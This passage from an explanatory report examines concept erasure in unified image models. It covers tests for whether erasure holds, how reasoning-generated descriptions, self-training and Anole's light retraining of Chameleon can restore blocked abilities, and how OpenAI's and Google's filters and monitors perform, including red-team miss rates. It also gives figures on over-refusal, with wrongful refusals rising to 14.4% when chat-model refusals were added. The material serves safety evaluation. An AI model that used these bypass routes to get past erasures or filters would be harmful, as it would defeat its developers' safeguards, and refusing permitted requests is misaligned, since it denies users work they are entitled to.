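The experiment would not be difficult. A researcher could erase churches from BAGEL and compare the detection rate across five conditions in both the edited and unedited models.

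| Text the edited model draws from | What frequent churches would show |
|---|---|
| "A church" | The erasure failed even for the name |
| "A church" and unrelated text of the same length | Extra text is enough to weaken the edit |
| "A church" and the model's own reasoning | Ordinary use of the reasoning mode brings churches back |
| The model's own description, without the name | The model can still describe a church and draw from the description |
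| Another model's description, without the name | The model can still draw a church, whether or not it can describe one |

Comparing the last two conditions would show where a failure comes from. If the edited model draws churches from another model's description but not from its own, the edit has damaged its verbal knowledge and left its drawing ability in place. Anyone could then bring churches back by writing the description themselves, so the reasoning mode's failure to do so would offer little protection.

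### Erasing over many descriptions

One proposed remedy is to train the erasure on more than the concept's name. Fan and colleagues argue that single-word prompts are not enough for generators built on language models, although their own training pairs still name the concept. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) uses a language model to write varied contexts for the concept, then erases the concept across all of them. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) adds images to the training, on the grounds that differently worded prompts can reactivate a concept erased through text alone. Both of these 2026 methods are for diffusion models.

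Obliviate's results suggest that descriptions should be added to a concept's name rather than replace it. For nudity, a list of related terms worked better than a single word, but for the Coca-Cola logo, a visual description worked far worse than the short name. That description included the brand's name, so surrounding a name with detail can weaken the training signal.

Broader erasure is also likely to damage similar concepts more. A description of a church mentions towers, stone walls and arched windows, which town halls also have. The methods in *EMMA* already have this problem. Before the edit, the model drew both unrelated and similar objects correctly about 94% of the time. After MACE erased an object, accuracy fell to 91.6% for unrelated objects and 79.4% for similar ones.

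*TEA* (2026) retrains only the text encoder, until it encodes prompts for the concept the same way as prompts for a harmless substitute. This is quick, but in a unified model the language model both encodes prompts and answers questions, so the same edit could make the model confuse an erased concept, such as churches, with its substitute in conversation. The paper leaves open, for later work, whether further training can reverse the edit.

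The test should use different descriptions from those used in training, however the engineer chose them. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that fixed sets of prompts can make an erasure seem more robust than it is. With a unified model, the tester can easily get new descriptions by asking the edited model itself for them.

### Training with reasoning switched on

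An engineer could instead run the erasure in the mode that might defeat it. For each training prompt, the model would write its own passage r, and the loss would apply to the picture drawn from both:

L = average of L_erase(prompt, r) over passages r that the model writes for the prompt

The engineer has to keep collecting new passages from the model during training, since an edit that blocks one description may lead the model to write another. To protect town halls, the engineer could train on pairs, as EAR does, matching each church passage with a similar one about a town hall so that the effects of their shared words largely cancel out. Nobody appears to have tested this kind of training.

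Niu and colleagues showed that training in one mode can change the other. They had BAGEL solve UniSandbox's tasks with written reasoning and used its own image understanding to keep only the correct pictures. They then removed the reasoning and trained the model to draw those pictures directly from the prompts. Training on 5,000 of the easiest arithmetic examples raised its direct scores at the three levels of difficulty from 0.07 to 0.29, from 0.06 to 0.27 and from 0.04 to 0.16.

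This kind of self-training is risky for an edited model. If written reasoning sometimes gets the model to draw a church again, and the model still recognises churches, it would keep that picture as a correct answer to "draw a church". Training on the picture would reconnect the name to the image. A developer using the technique to improve general quality could accidentally undo an erasure, unless the filter also rejected erased concepts.

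The same experiments show that such training can damage reasoning. Training BAGEL directly on two-step mapping tasks lowered its score with reasoning on those tasks from 0.57 to 0.18, apparently because the model learned to always draw the same one of the two objects. Starting with easier tasks and working up avoided this. An erasure that includes reasoning would need to be tested for similar damage on ordinary requests.

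### Checking the reasoning text

The easiest remedy leaves the weights unchanged. A second model, or the same one, checks the passage before drawing starts and stops the request if the passage describes an erased concept. Searching for the word "church" would not be enough, because the passage may describe a church without naming it. The checker needs verbal knowledge of what churches look like, which is a reason to preserve that knowledge during erasure.

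Having the checker add an instruction not to draw a church could backfire. When Xu and colleagues added a sentence to BAGEL's passage saying that an object was absent, the model left the object out 13 percentage points less often than when the passage didn't mention it. Replacing the description with one of a town hall should be safer.

A text check cannot detect what a model like BLIP3o retrieves through its learned queries, and it misses descriptions that users write themselves unless it also covers their prompts. For a company that runs the model on its own servers, checking the prompt, the reasoning and the finished picture may be more dependable than any erasure published so far. If the weights are public, anyone can run the model without these checks, so protection has to come from the edit itself, and an edit that covers only the concept's name is unlikely to be enough.

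## What released models show

Developers have already had to choose between changing a model's weights and adding checks outside the model. In 2024, Meta released a unified model that could understand images but not generate them, and other researchers restored image generation the following month. OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their image models private. The safeguards they describe include refusals, filters and training data selection, but not erasing concepts from a trained model.

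### Chameleon without image output

On 18 June 2024, Meta released two versions of Chameleon, with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters, under a research-only licence. The released versions accepted text and images but returned only text. Meta (2024) explained that it was holding back the image generation model for the time being, and that risks remained despite its precautions. (Its newsroom announcement, Meta's *Releasing New AI Research Models to Accelerate Innovation at Scale* (2024), leaves out this limit and describes a model that can output any combination of text and images.)

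Chameleon is the clearest public case of a developer removing image generation and keeping recognition. Users could ask the released model about a photograph of a church, but could not get it to draw one. Chameleon also shares more between the two tasks than the other open designs, so a developer can remove generation without losing recognition even when the two share weights.

However, Meta withheld image generation entirely, so it didn't have to do the hard part of erasing a concept, which is removing one thing, such as churches, while keeping similar things, such as town halls. Meta also didn't explain in its announcement how the released versions differ from the one that could generate images, so outsiders can't tell how many weights it changed, if any.

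*ANOLE* (Chern, Su and colleagues, 2024) restored image output by training fewer than 40 million parameters, under 0.6% of the smaller version, on 5,859 images and leaving the rest of Meta's released weights unchanged. The resulting model, Anole, generated images of dinosaurs in Times Square, coral reefs and pizza, and could illustrate its own recipes.

So little training is very unlikely to have taught the model what all these things look like. Most of that knowledge must already have been in the weights that Meta published. Of the possible results of erasure described earlier, the release resembles a cut link much more than a removal.

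There is little evidence of how well Anole generates images. Chern and colleagues show selected pictures but report no FID, no detection rates and no test of image understanding before and after restoring the ability. Still, the restored ability was good enough that *Thinking with Generated Images* (2025) uses Anole as its base model for research on systems that generate images as steps in their reasoning.

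Restoring image generation also left a safety gap. Meta had safety-tuned the versions it released, but those versions produced only text. Chern and colleagues warn that they took no steps to make Anole's images safe, and nobody has shown whether Meta's tuning carries over to image generation.

A single erased concept might be harder to restore than Chameleon's general ability to draw. EAR and Obliviate train a model's backbone against the concept itself, so training on a few thousand ordinary pictures would not necessarily restore the ability to draw an erased concept such as churches. Still, Chameleon retained nearly everything it needed for drawing even though it could not draw anything. Before publishing edited weights, a developer should test how much training it takes to bring the concept back.

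### OpenAI's rules for artists and real people

According to OpenAI's March 2025 system card, GPT-4o's image generation has safeguards at several stages. The chat model can refuse a request before image generation starts. Text and image classifiers can then block the prompt. After the image is generated, more classifiers and a multimodal monitor trained to reason about OpenAI's content policies can stop it from reaching the user.

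OpenAI acknowledges that the model can imitate some artists when a prompt names them. It added a refusal that triggers when a user asks for the style of a living artist. Unlike erasure, this leaves the model able to imitate the artist, so the protection works only when the system detects the request.

OpenAI tried to prevent its earlier DALL·E models from drawing any public figure. GPT-4o can often draw one from the name alone, and OpenAI chose to allow pictures of adult public figures, subject to its other rules, and to let people opt out. Removing one person at a time is a natural use for concept erasure, but OpenAI does not describe how it enforces an opt-out.

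Refusals can also block acceptable requests. OpenAI reran thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get around the safeguards. With only the prompt and output filters, the system produced forbidden content in 4.5% of cases and wrongly refused acceptable requests in 5.9%. Adding the chat model's refusals cut forbidden content to 2.9% but raised wrongful refusals to 14.4%. On prompts meant to resemble real use, the refusals made little difference to either rate. Erasure has a similar side effect when it degrades neighbouring concepts, but a developer can loosen a refusal rule without retraining the image generator.

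### What the model draws before the filters act

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, has the most useful figures for judging whether OpenAI has removed any concepts from the model. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, ran them through the model, and had an automated grader judge the results. It then checked which of the forbidden pictures its filters would have caught. Thinking mode, in which the model reasons and can search the web before drawing, produced so few forbidden pictures at first that OpenAI ran the prompts again to collect more.

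| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the check on the picture | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Of these, caught by the check on the prompt | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Of these, caught by either check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |

In standard mode, more than a fifth of these attempts produced a forbidden picture before the filters acted. The model can therefore draw much of what OpenAI forbids, and the filters are the main safeguard keeping it from users.

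Thinking mode, which reasons before drawing, produced fewer forbidden pictures because OpenAI trained it to turn a harmful request into a harmless one. This bears on the earlier question of whether reasoning might protect an erasure, but OpenAI added the reasoning, the tools and the safety training together, so the figures don't isolate the effect of reasoning. The filters also missed a larger share of thinking mode's forbidden pictures, so nearly the same proportion of all pictures would have been forbidden and passed the filters in both modes, 0.87% and 0.84%.

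OpenAI also relied on filters for one of the most serious risks it found. An expert on biological weapons judged that, in limited cases, Images 2.0 could draw infographics accurate enough to help a novice make dangerous substances. OpenAI wrote a separate policy for such images and had its safety model check every input and output against that policy.

OpenAI tested this kind of knowledge in the next version by prompting the model to draw a picture showing its working and final answer, then grading the answer. An image generator can therefore convey verbal knowledge by drawing words. Erasing what a dangerous object looks like would not necessarily stop the model from drawing a page of instructions for making it.

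### Images 2.5 and later

The September 2026 card for Images 2.5 describes much the same layers of safeguards, though language models now check each request before it reaches the image generator. In OpenAI's test with adversarial prompts, 1.09% of prompts produced a forbidden picture that got past the safeguards with one version of Images 2.5 and 1.41% with the other, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. OpenAI found none of these differences statistically significant.

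This card is less informative than its predecessor about what the model itself can draw. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with a test of 193 prompts, in which the safeguards blocked 172 and the better version answered 20 with a safe picture and one with an unsafe picture. But the blocked group appears to include requests that OpenAI stopped before drawing began, so we can't tell how many of the 172 the model would have drawn. Some categories are also very small. The extremism results are consistent with a test of only 39 prompts, so a perfect score there is compatible with a true failure rate of about 7%.

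OpenAI tries to limit what the model learns by using classifiers to reduce harmful material and personal information in the training data. This filtering affects the weights, but it happens before training and covers broad kinds of content. It also doesn't reliably remove a concept, since Stable Diffusion 2.0 still drew nudity after its makers had filtered the training images. In a unified model, filtering could also weaken recognition, because the model would learn from fewer examples of the forbidden content.

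OpenAI released Images 2.6 in November 2026. According to *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products. At that volume, a filter that missed one unwanted image per million requests would still let through about 4,000 a week. This is a reason to remove the ability to generate such images from the model's weights, even when the filters are very good.

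OpenAI's cards describe its main safeguards but not every training step, so they don't rule out undisclosed erasure. But the 22% figure shows that any such erasure in Images 2.0 was far from complete across the forbidden categories.

### Google's image models

Google gives less detail. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) describes a natively multimodal model that takes in text, images and audio. The web version, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, adds that internal safety teams took part in the model's development and that decisions about the model were informed by evaluations and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a card dated October 2026 for a newer image model, Nano Banana 2.1.

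Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*, for a related model that also edits video, is more specific about safeguards. Before training, Google used varied synthetic captions to help the model represent a wide range of concepts accurately, which is the opposite of erasing them. The filters that Google added after training, along with an invisible watermark, therefore have to prevent unwanted output.

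Google DeepMind says Omni Flash can change what people say in a video, but the company is restricting this ability for now, much as OpenAI does with the styles of living artists.

Google selected the training data more directly for Imagen 4, an earlier image generator. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* lists the removal of unsafe and violent images, and filters for captions that were unsafe or contained personal information. Like OpenAI's data filtering, this reduces what a model learns rather than editing a finished model.

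### UniSAFE: how often unified models produce harmful content

In *UniSAFE*, an independent study, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested 15 unified models from several developers on 6,802 cases. They turned each of 781 descriptions of harmful pictures into four requests: a text prompt, an edit to a photograph, a combination of two pictures, and a four-turn conversation. They also turned each of 1,226 descriptions of harmful text into three kinds of request. Where possible, they made each part of a request look harmless by itself.

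Three AI models judged every output, and their average ratings correlated closely with those of human raters on a sample (0.962). The table gives the percentage of cases with harmful output for six of the tested models. A dash means the researchers did not test the model on that task.

| Model | Picture from text | Edited picture | Two pictures combined | Four-turn editing | Text from text | Text from picture and text |
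|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4 | 29.0 | 34.8 | 31.3 | 6.2 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0 | 51.6 | 43.5 | 53.9 | 36.4 | 36.0 |
| BAGEL | 66.8 | 55.0 | – | 60.2 | 54.5 | 42.0 |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1 | – | – | – | 50.3 | 36.3 |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8 | 44.9 | 26.1 | 17.4 | 44.3 | 34.6 |
| Show-o | 60.6 | – | – | – | 15.5 | 5.3 |

The open models produced harmful pictures from more than half of the plain text prompts, so any safety training they received did not reliably prevent such output. The two commercial systems did better, at least partly because they refused many requests.

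Lee and colleagues conclude that safety is weaker for pictures than for text. The table fits that conclusion, but the harmful pictures and texts come from different descriptions and partly different categories, and the Gemini results come from two models, one for pictures and one for text. The comparison therefore can't show that a single set of weights treats the same content differently in pictures and text.

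The editing tasks matter for erasure because they can involve a concept without naming it. A user could upload a photograph of a church and ask for a different sky, and the model would have to redraw the church even though the prompt never mentions it. EAR and Obliviate were developed and evaluated with text prompts, so their results don't cover this case.

UniSAFE's second measure, the average of the judges' scores, helps separate refusal from inability. The judges gave a refusal 0, a harmless output 1, and a harmful output 2 or 3. GPT-5 averaged 0.78 when generating images from text, even though about a quarter of its results were harmful, so it must have refused many of the other requests. When Show-o responded to text inside an image, its harmful rate was 0% and its average was exactly 1.00, which means it never refused. Most likely it could not read the instructions. A model with a successfully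 erased concept would have the same scores.

### Can a model check its own pictures?

OpenAI checks pictures with separate models that depend heavily on recognition. The GPT-4o system card describes a classifier that looks for photorealistic children in uploaded photographs. At launch, OpenAI did not let users edit photographs that showed them. On a test set of almost 4,000 images, the classifier caught 97% of the photorealistic children, and 80% of the images it flagged did show one. OpenAI tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. Such a classifier is useful only if it can still recognise what the image generator must not produce.

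To test whether unified models could do this job themselves, Lee and colleagues asked each model whether its own output was unsafe and counted how often its answer matched the outside judges' verdict. Many of the leading models agreed only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. GPT-5, which produced the least harmful content, also scored low. Lee and colleagues report cases in which a model identified a request as harmful and still produced the output, but the overall scores suggest that a model's judgement would often be wrong.

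These scores cover policy violations, which take more judgement to identify than a church does, so a model might check for a simple concept much more reliably. But for nudity or violence, the results support OpenAI's use of a specially trained monitor. A model that judges its own pictures this poorly would also be of limited use as its own moderator, which weakens one practical argument for keeping recognition intact during erasure.

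### Comparing unified models with diffusion generators

Leng and colleagues compared five unified models (BAGEL, Janus, Janus-Pro, TokenFlow and VILA-U) with two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5. They collected 1,184 prompts for unsafe pictures and had each model draw each prompt ten times, which gave 82,880 pictures. They switched off all external safety filters, so the results reflect the models themselves. A commercial moderation service then labelled each picture as safe or unsafe.

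The unified models generally produced more unsafe pictures than the diffusion models. The gap was widest on 30 long, detailed prompts, where the average share of unsafe pictures was 61.3% for Janus-Pro and 30.0% for TokenFlow, the lowest of the five unified models. The share was 28.0% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 20.0% for its faster Turbo version.

But much of Stable Diffusion's apparent safety comes from the trouble with informal prompts that it also had on harmless requests, as described earlier. On the unsafe versions of the same 50 prompts, 80.0% of the pictures from Large and 66.0% from Turbo were garbled or showed only text, and the moderation service labelled 99.4% of these as safe. On Chinese translations of the long prompts, the rate of unsafe pictures was zero for both diffusion models, 19.7% for Janus-Pro and 24.3% for VILA-U.

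Leng and colleagues sensibly attribute the gap to better comprehension rather than to weaker safety training. The same problem affects detection rates after erasure, as the dark silhouettes in EAR's nudity test showed. Evaluators can guard against this by counting damaged pictures separately and reporting the detection rate for the intact ones.

### What a user can tell from outside

A user who asks for a picture and doesn't get it usually can't tell why. The chat model may have refused, a filter may have blocked the prompt or the finished picture, or the model may be unable to draw the subject. A harmless substitute can also have different causes. OpenAI's thinking mode redirects some requests on purpose, and a model edited with EAR draws open terrain when asked for a church.

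Some clues point to a filter. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reports that users made many pictures in the style of the animation studio Ghibli soon after GPT-4o's image generation launched, but that ChatGPT sometimes blocked such requests. The style was evidently still in the model. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a complaint on Google's developer forum, a user says the system began blocking ordinary fashion pictures that it had previously produced. The block had the label IMAGE_SAFETY, which identifies it as a filter.

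Error messages can also help. Lee and colleagues distinguished requests blocked by the whole system from those the model refused in text it generated. For image requests, they found only system blocks in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. An error message from such a block shows that a filter acted, but not what the model would have drawn without it.

Leng and colleagues left TokenFlow out of one comparison because it cannot produce sexually explicit pictures, even with external filters off. Its developers may have filtered the training data, or the model may draw such scenes badly. A tester who sees only the pictures could not distinguish either case from a successful erasure.

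However many times a model refuses to draw a church, it may still be able to, and a single picture of one would prove that it can. The test proposed earlier for open models, generating many pictures from neutral prompts, is inconclusive for a commercial system because an output filter could remove every church before the tester sees it. The developer would have to publish how often the concept appears before any filtering, as OpenAI did for forbidden content in general with Images 2.0, or give outside testers access to the unfiltered model.
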